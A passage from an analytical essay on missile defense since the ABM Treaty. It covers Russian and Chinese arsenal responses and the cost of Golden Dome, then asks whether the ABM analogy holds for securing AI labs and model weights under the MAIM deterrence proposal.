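Peters also argues that mutual vulnerability no longer makes sense with three major nuclear powers, because any two acting together might gain first-strike superiority over the third. This is a reason to want more protection, but China could make the same argument. It could count American and Russian missiles together, or fear that the United States would add a shield to an arsenal already much larger than China's.

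Uncertainty may also hold back the shield's owner. A can expect only 6 warheads to get through if two untried systems both work on the same day. If its first strike destroys 80 percent of B's force instead of 90, B has 60 warheads left and 36 arrive. If the shield also stops only half of the warheads it engages, 45 arrive. Glaser and Fetter, who opposed the American system, agreed that leaders would have little confidence in a shield untested against a real enemy's missiles, and thought it would do little to make them bolder. Even if both systems perform as planned, the chance that A stops all 30 warheads is about one in 800.

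B's planners will make the opposite assumptions. If they fear that A can destroy 95 percent of their force, they must plan for only 15 warheads surviving and 3 getting through A's defense. A cautious official in A may expect to lose 36 cities and rule out an attack, while a cautious official in B, looking at the same forces, expects to hit only 3 cities and asks for more warheads. A's doubts make a deliberate attack less likely, but they won't stop the arms race unless B can see them and trust that they will last.

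Supporters also point out that a shield able to engage 30 warheads has a good chance of stopping one launched by mistake, especially if A fires several interceptors at it. Three interceptors would stop it 99 percent of the time if each worked 80 percent of the time and they failed independently. But Glaser and Fetter thought that most accidental or unauthorized Russian attacks would be much larger. A single submarine carried between 48 and 200 warheads, and the shield in the example would let at least 24 through. A leader who wrongly believed that an American attack was under way would probably order a massive strike.

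Nobody knows how likely such accidents are. *Keeping National Missile Defense in Perspective*, in Issues in Science and Technology, suggests that defense against large asteroids might deserve priority over missile defense, since scientists can at least calculate the odds of an impact. If Russia responded to the shield by keeping more missiles ready to launch, the shield could cause more accidents than it stopped.

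### When each side is right

The argument for leaky shields is strongest when the weaker country's surviving force is far larger than the shield can stop. If 150 of B's warheads would survive A's strike, the shield stops 24 and 126 arrive, more than any sane leader would accept. A can then protect itself against small attacks and stray missiles without giving B much reason to worry. Glaser and Fetter thought a limited American shield could coexist with a Russian force of more than 1,000 warheads if most of that force could survive an attack. They also favored interceptors based near North Korea that would hit missiles soon after launch, because these interceptors could not reach missiles fired from deep inside Russia or China.

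The critics have the better case when A can destroy most of B's missiles on the ground and A's shield is about as large as the force that remains. In 2001 China had about 20 long-range missiles, each with one warhead. Even if all of them had survived an American attack, 100 interceptors would have allowed five shots at each. China could afford to build more missiles and make them harder to find, as Glaser and Fetter expected, but that takes years.

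B also has to consider how quickly A could expand the shield. The radars, satellites and command systems take longest to build, and once they are working, A can expand the shield by adding interceptors. If A can do this faster than B can hide its missiles or build new ones, a shield that is harmless today may still give B a reason to start building more missiles. Glaser and Fetter thought B could offset this with a larger force, or by being able to expand its force about as fast as A expands the shield.

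## What has happened since the ABM Treaty ended?

On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush gave Russia six months' notice that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty. He said the treaty kept his government from developing ways to protect Americans against missile attacks by terrorists or "rogue states", a term American officials used for countries such as North Korea, Iran and Iraq. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002.

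The end of the treaty was a chance to test McNamara's action-reaction argument. If he was right, Russia and China should have built more missiles, or missiles better at getting past a shield, once the United States was free to build defenses. Supporters of withdrawal expected that a small defense against weak countries would provoke neither response. The Heritage Foundation (2024) treats the claim that defenses are destabilizing as a theory that many people believed while the treaty was in force, and largely blames the treaty for the fact that American defenses did not mature.

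### What the United States built

The main defense of American territory is the Ground-based Midcourse Defense system. According to the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed*, the Missile Defense Agency activated it in 2004, and it has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California.

The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) counts 20 intercept tests since 1999, of which 11 succeeded. The Pentagon has consistently rated the tests as unrealistic. Only two used targets with the range of an intercontinental missile. In every successful test, the organizers chose a time when the sun would light the target brightly against a dark sky. When they included decoys, they made them much brighter or dimmer than the warhead and programmed the interceptor in advance to use the difference.

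If each interceptor works 55 percent of the time, four fired at one warhead should destroy it about 96 percent of the time. That assumes the four fail independently, but a decoy that fools one will probably fool them all. Firing four at a time would also use up the whole stock on 11 targets. The Pentagon's testing office has concluded that the system can stop a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. The physicists thought it might be able to do that, but little more. The Missile Defense Agency disputed the 2022 edition of their report, according to Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022).

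Russia and China had to consider more than these 44 interceptors. A 1999 law required the Pentagon to defend against "limited" attacks, and Congress deleted that word in 2016. In November 2020 a Navy ship near Hawaii destroyed an intercontinental-range target with an SM-3 IIA, an interceptor designed for shorter-range missiles. The test conditions were favorable, but the Navy planned to have 60 ships that could carry such interceptors, possibly hundreds of interceptors in all. In 2019 James Miller, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, had warned that plans to use the SM-3 IIA against intercontinental missiles would lead China to expand its arsenal substantially and Russia to resist further cuts, according to the American Physical Society. His warning came two years before anyone outside China reported its new missile fields.

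### Russia's smaller arsenal and new weapons

President Vladimir Putin called the American withdrawal a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads. START II had never entered into force, so Russia gave up little. Still, keeping those missiles was a cheap way to ensure that Russia could overwhelm a future missile defense.

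Russia did not build more missiles, however. Its deployed strategic warheads fell from more than 6,000 in 2001 to a declared 1,549 in September 2022, a drop far too large for changes in the counting rules to explain. The United States was making similar cuts, and Russia's Soviet-era missiles were wearing out. The prediction that missile defense makes a rival add missiles was wrong for Russia, at least while the defense was small.

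Russia responded by designing new weapons. In March 2018 Putin showed several of them to parliament and presented them as an answer to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty and the missile defenses that followed.

| Weapon | How it avoids American interceptors | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Avangard | Glides and maneuvers in the upper atmosphere, mostly below the height at which the Alaskan interceptors work | In service since December 2019 |
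| Sarmat | A heavy missile that can carry many warheads, or approach over the South Pole | First full flight test in April 2022 |
| Burevestnik | A nuclear-powered cruise missile that flies low and can take a very long route | Russia announced a long test flight in October 2025 |
| Poseidon | A nuclear-powered torpedo that travels under water | Russia announced a test in October 2025 |

Avangard has the clearest connection to missile defense, but the connection is hard to date. It descends from a glide vehicle that Soviet engineers designed to counter SDI and flew in 1990. Russia tested a glide vehicle again in February 2004, less than two years after the treaty ended. The 2002 withdrawal cannot have inspired the original design, though it may have helped the designers keep their funding.

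Russia's Yars-M is another new missile design that resembles an older one, according to *Space-based Missile Defense* (Wright, 2026). A missile usually releases its warheads one at a time from a small final stage, but the Yars-M reportedly gives each warhead its own engine, partly to make interception harder. Soviet designers studied a similar modular missile in the 1980s, though the Yars-M splits up later in its flight.

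Other new Russian weapons have less to do with American homeland defenses. Kinzhal, an air-launched missile that Putin also presented in 2018, has too short a range to be a response to interceptors in Alaska. When Russia fired its new Oreshnik missile at Ukraine in November 2024, Putin called the launch a response to Ukrainian strikes on Russia with American and British missiles.

Forty-four interceptors could not have stopped a full Russian attack, so Russia had little need for a nuclear-powered torpedo to get past them. The new weapons make more sense if Russian planners were thinking about retaliating with only the forces that survived an American first strike, or about defenses the United States might build later. Putin also had an audience at home, since he gave the 2018 speech less than three weeks before a presidential election.

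### China's larger arsenal

China's arsenal has grown much as McNamara would have predicted. In 2001 it had about 20 long-range missiles. The Pentagon's annual report on the Chinese military put China's stockpile of warheads in the low 200s in 2020. The December 2025 edition put it in the low 600s as of 2024 and projected more than 1,000 by 2030. In 2021 American researchers found about 300 new missile silos in satellite photographs of China's northern deserts, and the Pentagon believes China has loaded missiles into more than 100 of them. These are American estimates, since China does not publish the size of its arsenal.

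The American Physical Society argues that American missile defense plans gave China a reason to expand its arsenal, because the interceptors in Alaska, in California and at sea would far outnumber the Chinese missiles likely to survive an American first strike. It also suggests that China may have built the silos to make such a strike harder, in which case they were a response to American offensive weapons.

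The timing doesn't settle whether China's build-up was a response to American missile defense. The number of interceptors in Alaska and California was not growing when the build-up accelerated, and China must have planned the silo fields before the Navy's test in November 2020. In 2022 the Biden administration dropped Navy interceptors from its plans for homeland defense, and China kept building. These facts count against the view that China was reacting to the defenses that existed. They fit better with Wu Riqiang's explanation of China's objections to THAAD, which was that China feared what the United States might build in the future.

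### Golden Dome

In January 2025, President Trump ordered a defense of the whole country against all types of missiles, including those launched by Russia or China. The plan, later named Golden Dome, includes interceptors in orbit that would hit missiles while their engines are still burning. In the same order, Trump asked for ways to destroy missiles before launch. American officials had long denied that their defenses had anything to do with a first strike, and this request made the denial harder to believe.

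Interceptors in low orbit circle the Earth, so only a few are near any launch site at a given moment. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system broadly matching the order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* reports that 7,800 interceptors in orbit would account for $743 billion of this and could engage only ten missiles at once. Firing twice at each of the ten requires 20 interceptors within reach, or one in every 390. Atmospheric drag would bring each satellite down after about five years, so the United States would have to buy roughly 30,000 of them.

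Rocket launches have become much cheaper since the United States last considered such a system, Brilliant Pebbles, which succeeded SDI's first plans. FPRI's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) points to Starlink, a commercial network of more than 10,000 satellites, as a sign of what cheaper launches make possible. But the CBO estimate already assumes a very low launch price of $500 a kilogram, and launches still make up less than 5 percent of the cost of the orbiting interceptors. The satellites themselves, at $22 million each, account for most of the rest.

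The American Physical Society's estimates are similar. It calculated that defending against ten Hwasong-15s, a liquid-fueled North Korean missile, would take about 4,000 interceptors if they fired almost automatically. Giving the operators 30 seconds to decide would raise this to 5,500, at a cost of up to $180 billion. North Korea could add an eleventh missile for about $20 million, and the United States would have to spend roughly a thousand times as much to defend against it. In McNamara's 1966 figures, the defense had to spend at most four times as much as the offense.

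North Korea also has a newer missile, the Hwasong-18, whose solid fuel burns out in less than three minutes. A system able to stop one would cost about four times as much as a system able to stop one Hwasong-15. Wright examined a proposal by the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton for up to 2,000 satellites weighing 40 to 80 kilograms each. He estimated that the part that homes in on the missile would weigh about 30 kilograms without fuel. An interceptor also needs a rocket to leave orbit and reach the missile in time, and most of its weight is propellant. Wright concluded that no system with such light satellites could do what the company promised. Even a heavier system would have weaknesses, since an enemy could shoot down a few satellites to open a gap or launch many missiles from one place at once.

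General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, puts its cost at about $185 billion through 2035. He says the CBO estimate does not describe the system he is building, but outsiders cannot check this because the Pentagon has not published the design. Defense One (2026) reported that he promised not to produce the orbiting interceptors if they prove unaffordable. Without them, the CBO's version would cost $448 billion.

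The first stage is much more modest than what Trump ordered. El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028* reports that this stage is meant to deter an attack by a rogue state or a "decapitation" strike (a surprise attack on the country's leaders). A second stage would follow by 2035. Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM’s JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome* suggests that the 2028 version might be little more than the existing system with some shorter-range batteries added.

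Golden Dome's funding was unsettled in November 2026. The administration had asked for about $17 billion, nearly all of it in a separate budget bill that Congress had not passed. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* proposed $9.4 billion through the ordinary budget. The government was running on stopgap funding due to expire on 11 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026). In DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026), the program's deputy director said work was continuing with the previous year's money.

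Russia and China reacted to the US Golden Dome plan long before the system had any weapons. In a joint statement in May 2025, they called the plan "deeply destabilizing" and objected that it ignored the link between offensive and defensive weapons. China's foreign ministry said the plan raised the risk of an arms race in space and urged the United States to abandon it. The Kremlin's spokesman was milder later that month, calling the plan a sovereign matter for the United States and a reason to resume talks on strategic stability.

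China has more reason for alarm than Russia because orbiting interceptors positioned to stop North Korean missiles would also pass within reach of Chinese ones. The American Physical Society notes that the United States could choose orbits that miss Russia's present launch sites, though it could easily extend the system to cover them later. The interceptors could also attack satellites, perhaps even those in the highest orbits, so a rival might fear them as offensive weapons, as Soviet leaders feared SDI's lasers.

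The CBO analysts who priced the system wrote that Russia or China could overwhelm it with their existing forces, but might build more missiles anyway to be sure of keeping that ability.

### The end of New START

New START, signed in 2010, limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Its preamble acknowledged the link between offensive and defensive weapons, but the treaty left missile defenses almost unrestricted. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but promised to keep to the limits. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe them for a year after the treaty ended if the United States did the same. He warned that American plans for missile defense, including interceptors in space, could undo this offer. The United States had not formally accepted when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

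While the treaty lasted, Russia could not respond to larger American missile defenses by deploying more warheads unless it broke the limit. This makes its falling warhead numbers weaker evidence, though Russia had agreed to the limit after the United States began building defenses. Both countries can now take warheads out of storage and put them on missiles they already have, which is much quicker than building new missiles. If Russia does this, it will be hard to tell whether it is responding to Golden Dome or to additional American warheads. The United States has its own reason to add warheads, because China's arsenal is growing and no treaty has ever limited it.

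### How much of the build-up is due to defenses?

American interceptors and offensive weapons threaten China's deterrent together, so nobody can give each a fixed share of the blame. In Glaser and Fetter's formula, the number of warheads China needs to offset the interceptors depends on what share of its warheads would survive an American first strike. If each of the 44 interceptors works 55 percent of the time, together they would stop about 24 warheads. If only a tenth of China's warheads would survive, China would need about 240 more to get 24 extra ones through, which is more than half of the roughly 400 it added between the Pentagon's estimates for 2020 and 2024. If half would survive, it would need only about 48.

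A Chinese planner could want more missiles even if the United States had no interceptors. If China had 200 warheads and a tenth survived a first strike, it could retaliate with only 20. American weapons have become better at destroying missiles on the ground, partly because a new fuze makes submarine-launched warheads more effective against silos. Precise non-nuclear weapons add to the danger, because the United States might use them against Chinese missiles without starting a nuclear war itself. Building hundreds of silos is a sensible response, since an attacker has to target all of them, even the empty ones.

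China might also want a larger arsenal to discourage the United States from defending Taiwan, or from threatening to use nuclear weapons if it were losing a war there. This would help explain why China has nuclear missiles that can reach American bases in Asia but not the United States. Interceptors in Alaska could never have threatened those missiles.

Chinese leaders may also want the arsenal of a great power. Tong Zhao, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment, has argued that they think a bigger arsenal will make the United States accept China's rise. If he is right, limiting American defenses would do little to slow the build-up. But a government that wants more missiles for prestige can also fear missile defenses, and it will find them convenient to blame in public.

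The United States has also reacted to its rivals' weapons. General Chance Saltzman, the head of the Space Force, defended Golden Dome in 2025 by pointing to China's investment in hypersonic and space weapons, according to TWZ. Russia had presented its own hypersonic glider as an answer to American defenses. McNamara predicted this sort of cycle.

American missile defenses probably explain much of the design of Russia's new weapons, since there seems to be little other reason to build a nuclear-powered cruise missile. They do not appear to have made Russia's arsenal larger, though they may have made Russia less willing to cut it further. They were probably a real cause of China's build-up, but American offensive weapons alone could have justified much of it. Better estimates of China's warheads and silos would not show how much each contributed, because both would give China reason to build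 a larger arsenal. Historians have Kataev's papers on the Soviet response to SDI, but nothing comparable is public for China, or for Russia since 2002.

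## Who has applied this argument to AI labs, and does it hold?

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang used the ABM Treaty as a model for AI in *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, nearly 23 years after the treaty ended. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper is about AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. They expect that a country with the only such system could dominate all the others, so they think rivals would threaten to sabotage any project to build one. They call this claim MAIM, an allusion to MAD.

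This kind of deterrence lasts only as long as each country's AI projects are easy to attack. If a government put its data centers beyond the reach of hackers and missiles, its rivals could no longer stop its AI projects. The paper therefore proposes, citing the ABM Treaty, that governments reach understandings not to fortify data centers. Apart from the risk of escalation, the paper considers it implausible that security could keep out a superpower.

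Hendrycks explained why later that month in a podcast interview, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025). He called American AI "basically an open book" to China. He said one undiscovered flaw in Slack, the messaging program that lab employees use, would let Chinese intelligence follow nearly everything at the leading companies. He doubted that the companies could secure themselves against a state without dismissing their Chinese researchers, who made up a double-digit percentage of the top staff, and requiring everyone else to have security clearances. He said these measures would take years and make the companies less competitive, and he thought they would also destabilize relations between the superpowers.

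The paper can still favor security against terrorists and insiders, because the threat of sabotage deters governments that have AI projects to lose, and a terrorist group has none. A group that stole a model might use it to develop a biological weapon, which would endanger China as much as the United States, so an American lab that keeps terrorists out doesn't deprive China of anything it wants. Hendrycks compared this to the Biological Weapons Convention, which he thinks superpowers support because they don't want others to have a "poor man's" atom bomb.

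### Copying, observing and disabling

A foreign government that can break into an AI lab can copy the model, monitor the project's progress, or disable the project. People who argue about "hardening" AI labs often discuss all three at once, although each leads to a different argument against hardening.

If a rival can copy the leader's model, it never falls far behind, so it has less reason to fear the leader. Securing the weights prevents this copying and makes the lead last longer. The closest nuclear counterpart is guarding the design of a bomb, which the United States tried to do during the Manhattan Project, though Soviet spies still got the secrets.

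A rival that can observe the project can tell whether a breakthrough is near, but one that sees nothing may assume the worst, as American officials did when they could not tell what the Tallinn system was for. The ABM Treaty limited interceptors, and it dealt with this problem separately by banning interference with satellites.

A rival that can disable the project can threaten to do so. This is the closest parallel to missile defense, because fortifying a data center removes the threat to destroy it, just as a missile shield would have removed the threat to destroy a city.

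| What the rival can do | What prevents it | What the rival then fears | Closest nuclear counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the model | Weight security | A lead that lasts | Guarding bomb designs |
| Observe progress | Secrecy about research and computing | A breakthrough it cannot see | Hiding weapons from satellites |
| Disable the project | Fortified, hidden or dispersed data centers | A project it cannot stop | Defending cities against missiles |

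Weight security mainly prevents copying. A lab whose weights were impossible to steal could still lose its data center to a missile or its electricity to sabotage at the nearest power plant, and satellites would still show how large the data center was.

The measures do overlap in cyberspace. A lab that keeps hackers out of its network to protect the weights also keeps out hackers who want to read its messages or corrupt its training runs. Better vetting of employees stops saboteurs and informants as well as thieves. So a rival that never planned to steal anything could still object to very strong weight security because of what else it prevents.

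Strong protection against theft may also make a project easier to destroy. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, December 2024), published three months before *Superintelligence Strategy*, noted that extreme security would probably require concentrating the work in very few places, where a single military attack could do more damage. Spreading the work across many data centers protects it from an attack but leaves more places where someone might steal the weights. A government that wants to prevent both has to compromise, and a rival may learn something about the government's fears from the compromise it chooses.

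### Does stealing models keep the peace?

Katzke and Futerman present the argument about copying as a dilemma in which the United States fails to get a safe lead either way. If spies can steal from an American superintelligence project, America's adversaries may keep pace with it. If spies can't, the project may provoke a military attack.

They were criticizing people who want the United States to race for superintelligence, and they granted those people's assumptions that it would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. On those assumptions, they argued, racing is self-defeating and the United States should seek an agreement with China. They did not conclude that labs should allow theft. The dilemma is much weaker if superintelligence would not be decisive, or if Chinese leaders doubt that it would.

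In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney cited the possibility of theft to question whether MAIM describes the world correctly. They thought China was only about six months behind the United States and could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. If so, the United States might never gain a lead large enough to be worth attacking.

A defender of *Superintelligence Strategy* replied in a comment below the article that stealing weights is arguably a form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. On this view, a lab that secures its weights deprives its rivals of their mildest means of sabotage. But this stretches the meaning of "sabotage", because a company whose weights are stolen still has them and can continue its research, which it could not do if it lost its data center. Rivals may still be able to sabotage a lab whose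 weights they can no longer steal.

In a later essay of his own, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney broke the case for MAIM into claims and estimated how likely each was. He gave a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If it did, he gave a 60 percent chance that China would respond with attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months. If China did attack, he gave a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three would happen.

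Delaney listed theft among the reasons why China might not attack. If China could still steal weights well into a period of very fast progress, there might never be a large lead, and so no need for violence. By that reasoning, weight security would raise his 60 percent estimate of the chance of an attack. On his figures, the worst outcome, in which China attacks and the United States presses on, has a 17 percent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). Delaney did not say how much difference weight security would make, but if it raised the chance of an attack to 80 percent, the chance of the worst outcome would rise to about 22 percent.

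Delaney also gave a reason to doubt that theft would help so much. China has fewer advanced chips, so it might fall behind even with identical models. A thief with a tenth of the computing power can run only a tenth as many copies of a model, which would matter a great deal if the copies were doing the research. A single theft would also not be enough, because the leader would soon have a better model.

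Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a response to MAIM's critics, came closest to saying that weight security could start a war. They suggested that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of either disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. This fear is plausible, but Russia is an odd example of a country that needs to steal models, because it probably also lacks the data centers to get much out of them. It would have more to lose from being unable to disrupt its rivals' projects, and weight security alone would not stop it from doing that.

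### What can a rival see?

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out that MAIM requires the United States and China to follow each other's most advanced work, and that both are likely to misjudge it. They might miss signs that a rival is about to become dominant, or mistake ordinary research for such signs and attack for no reason. Hendrycks and Khoja agreed that poor visibility makes conflict more likely but said this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They proposed more transparency. If they are right, a lab that shuts out foreign spies without offering rivals another way to check on it makes both mistakes more likely.

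Katzke and Futerman used a simple game to show why confidence that a rival will hold back matters. Each country chooses to hold back or race. In their example, both score 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. A country that thinks its rival will hold back with probability p expects 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from racing, so holding back is better if p is above 1/9, or about 11 percent.

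At that threshold, a country could tolerate a lot of secrecy. But the threshold depends on how attractive it is to race alone. Katzke and Futerman scored this at 2 because they expected a lone racer to risk war, losing control of the AI, and losing its own democracy. A government that scored it at 9 would hold back only if it were more than 50 percent sure that its rival would too. Secrecy at the rival's labs would then matter much more.

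They were fairly optimistic that outsiders could see enough. A superintelligence project would need enormous data centers, which satellites can find without inside help. Wildeford and Delaney were less sure, since developers might learn to train models across many sites or build underground. Even seeing a data center does not reveal what its computers are doing. *Superintelligence Strategy* puts the most emphasis on deterring an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help. From orbit, this could look much like a data center serving ordinary customers.

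*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found this part of the argument circular. MIRI has long warned about superintelligence, but it notes that the essay gives only its author's views. Hendrycks and colleagues had said that states could use the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections. But a state can't credibly threaten to attack a rival for crossing a line unless it can see whether the rival has crossed it, and for that it needs the inspections first.

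The essay proposes drawing the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centers. It does not discuss weight security, but the change would make weight security less of an obstacle. A government can count chips and data centers without reading a lab's messages, so a lab could secure its weights without hiding anything that mattered to the agreement. Such a line would also stop a good deal of useful AI, and a government might reject it for that reason.

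### Data centers as cities or as missile silos

MAIM's critics also doubt that sabotage would work. If it wouldn't, fortifying a data center takes little away from a rival. MIRI's essay argued that sabotage would usually cause only a delay, because developers who found a corrupted training run could go back to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have. In war games the author had seen, American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides but stopped neither. The author acknowledged that this was a small sample.

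The RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr further objected in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney added that the United States might deter even a cyberattack, because its 2018 nuclear policy suggested it might answer a sufficiently damaging one with nuclear weapons.

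Hendrycks and Khoja replied that the largest data centers are too big and give off too much heat to hide underground easily, and that the supply of the best chips is fragile enough for a powerful state to block it for months or years. They also said that deterrence can be useful without stopping a project completely, because a government that expects attacks has to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research.

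If sabotage can only delay the leader, the rival needs a way to catch up in the meantime, and the quickest would be to steal the model. Weight security therefore matters more than it would if sabotage could stop a project outright, because a rival that can't copy the model has to use the delay for its own research. A six-month delay would help a country two years behind much less than a country six months behind.

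Mazarr mainly argues that MAIM gets the Cold War backwards. Nuclear deterrence rested on forces that could survive a first strike, whereas MAIM requires both sides to remain vulnerable to attack and keep threatening one. He would prefer that governments promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and make such attacks harder by hiding, dispersing and defending AI infrastructure. He also wants much better cybersecurity throughout society. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also draws on the Cold War to argue that a more resilient AI industry would help deter conflict.

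The ABM Treaty can support either side of this argument, since it banned nationwide defenses but let each country protect a field of missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues treat data centers like Cold War cities, which must stay exposed to deter their owner from aggression. Mazarr treats them more like missile silos, which must be able to survive an attack so that nobody is tempted to launch one.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM works by attacking first. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program, and they think critics should not judge it by the conditions that made MAD work. That is a fair defense of MAIM, but it weakens the appeal to the ABM Treaty, because the treaty's supporters wanted to limit defenses so that both countries could retaliate, while Hendrycks and Khoja want to limit them so that both can launch preventive attacks.

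The better comparison depends on how large the lead is and how quickly it grows. If the United States and China have similar AI systems, protecting both countries' data centers leaves neither able to disarm the other. If one is far ahead, protecting its data centers lets it keep its lead. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields, so that no country suddenly gains an overwhelming advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja think AI doing its own research could turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody can close. If progress is gradual, a rival shut out of a lab has years to respond without violence.

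Mazarr admits that perceptions could matter as much as reality. A government that wrongly expected a sudden leap might still attack. The promises of restraint he proposes would have to persuade that government too, and he concedes that the United States and China trust each other too little for promises alone to be enough.

### Would hardening look like a bid for dominance?

*Superintelligence Strategy* and its defenders claim that hardening an AI project would affect how rivals see a country as well as what they can do to it. Hendrycks and Khoja imagine a government that rejects calls for transparency, endures escalating attacks and then hardens its AI project. They write that other countries would then have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions".

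In this example, most of the confirmation comes from what the government did before the hardening, when it refused to negotiate and ignored several warnings. A company that encrypts its weights in ordinary circumstances, to keep them from competitors or criminals, has done neither. Hendrycks and Khoja say only that countries should avoid hardening in ways that others could see as a drastic escalation.

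Rivals could learn more from some kinds of hardening than from others. Keeping out thieves doesn't require putting a data center under a mountain, so a rival that saw one being built there would reasonably conclude that the owner expected an attack. Encryption and staff vetting are useful against almost everyone, so by Montgomery's reasoning a rival would learn little from them.

Some people who favor hardening have described its purpose in ways that would worry a rival. Wildeford and Delaney considered a strategy in which the United States protects its AI projects, hides their progress and threatens massive retaliation against anyone who attacks them. They called it risky, but not obviously riskier than accepting MAIM without clear agreements, and noted that it "retains the option of decisive US victory". They also wrote that the United States might not want to give up on a potential "bid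 for dominance". Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". A Chinese analyst who read these statements would not need to infer such aims from a lab's security measures, but might take those measures more seriously as a result.

Delaney's policy advice shows how closely views about security depend on views about dominance. He says people who prefer MAIM should oppose level 5, the top of RAND's scale of model weight security, so that rivals can see more of what a lab is doing and can stop it with a cyberattack instead of a missile. People who prefer an American race to superintelligence should fortify data centers, learn to spread training among many sites, and try to convince China that the United States does not plan to crush it.

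His case against level 5 is about observing and disabling, so it would be much weaker if a lab could protect its weights that well while still letting rivals check on its work. Katzke and Futerman cite two political scientists, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that allowing inspection without weakening security is the main difficulty in arms control. Inspectors have to see enough to know that a state is keeping its promises, but not so much that they make the state less safe. Similarly, an inspector with enough access to test a model's abilities might have enough to help someone steal it.

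The Baruch Plan is a closer precedent for a rival suspecting an attempt to lock in a technological lead. The United States presented the plan in 1946, and under it countries would have handed dangerous nuclear activities to an international organization. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, reports that Boudreaux and colleagues concluded the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw an attempt to cement American nuclear dominance. They argue that the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other.

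The Baruch Plan supports the idea that a country that is behind will distrust arrangements that keep it behind. It is weaker evidence about weight security, because the plan would have required the Soviet Union to give something up, while a lab that protects its weights only stops China from taking them.

### What has China said?

All the writers in this debate predict how China or Russia would react, but none quotes an official from either country who has reacted that way. Neither the Chinese government, nor a state newspaper, nor any named Chinese analyst appears to have argued that securing an American lab's model weights threatens China in the way a missile shield would. The claim that China sees weight security as a bid for dominance is therefore an inference.

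Hendrycks acknowledged in the podcast that he was describing where the world might be later and was not claiming that China currently talked this way. Six months later, he and Khoja wrote that people should assume Chinese analysts are as alert to the strategic importance of AI as American ones. That may be sensible for a military planner, but it is still only an assumption. McNamara made a similar one about Soviet planners and was surprised by Kosygin.

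Western analysts' reports of Chinese views point the other way. According to Mazarr, most reports agree that Chinese experts do not see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching. They see the competition as gradual and care as much about using AI throughout the economy as about having the best model. They also see long-term advantages in open-weight models, which anyone can download, as a way to gain influence over AI networks worldwide. Mazarr doesn't name the experts or the reports, so this is second-hand evidence. Delaney similarly notes that influential people in China seem more skeptical than Americans that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence.

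If these accounts are right, China's leaders have little reason for now to see a lab's security as a bid for dominance. That could change if they came to believe that a short lead might become permanent. Delaney thought they were likely to come to fear an American superintelligence, partly because he expected their awareness to grow greatly in the coming years.

To support the missile-defense comparison, a Chinese official or analyst would have to say that the United States could use its lead in AI to coerce or disarm China, and that protecting the labs from spies makes this more likely. China's objections to American controls on chip exports don't supply this missing evidence, because China would have commercial reasons to resent limits on what its companies can buy even if it had no fear of American AI. The same is true of complaints that American companies keep their strongest models from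 Chinese customers, and of denials that Chinese companies copy those models.

China's silence about weight security is weaker evidence that it isn't worried than silence about missile defense would be. China could openly object to THAAD because everyone knew it had nuclear missiles and expected it to want them to work. It cannot easily complain that an American company has made its weights harder to steal without suggesting that it meant to steal them. If China were worried, it would probably protest about something else, such as American secrecy or military uses of AI, and spend more on its own research or on ways to sabotage American projects.

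## What can a rival do if it cannot steal the weights?

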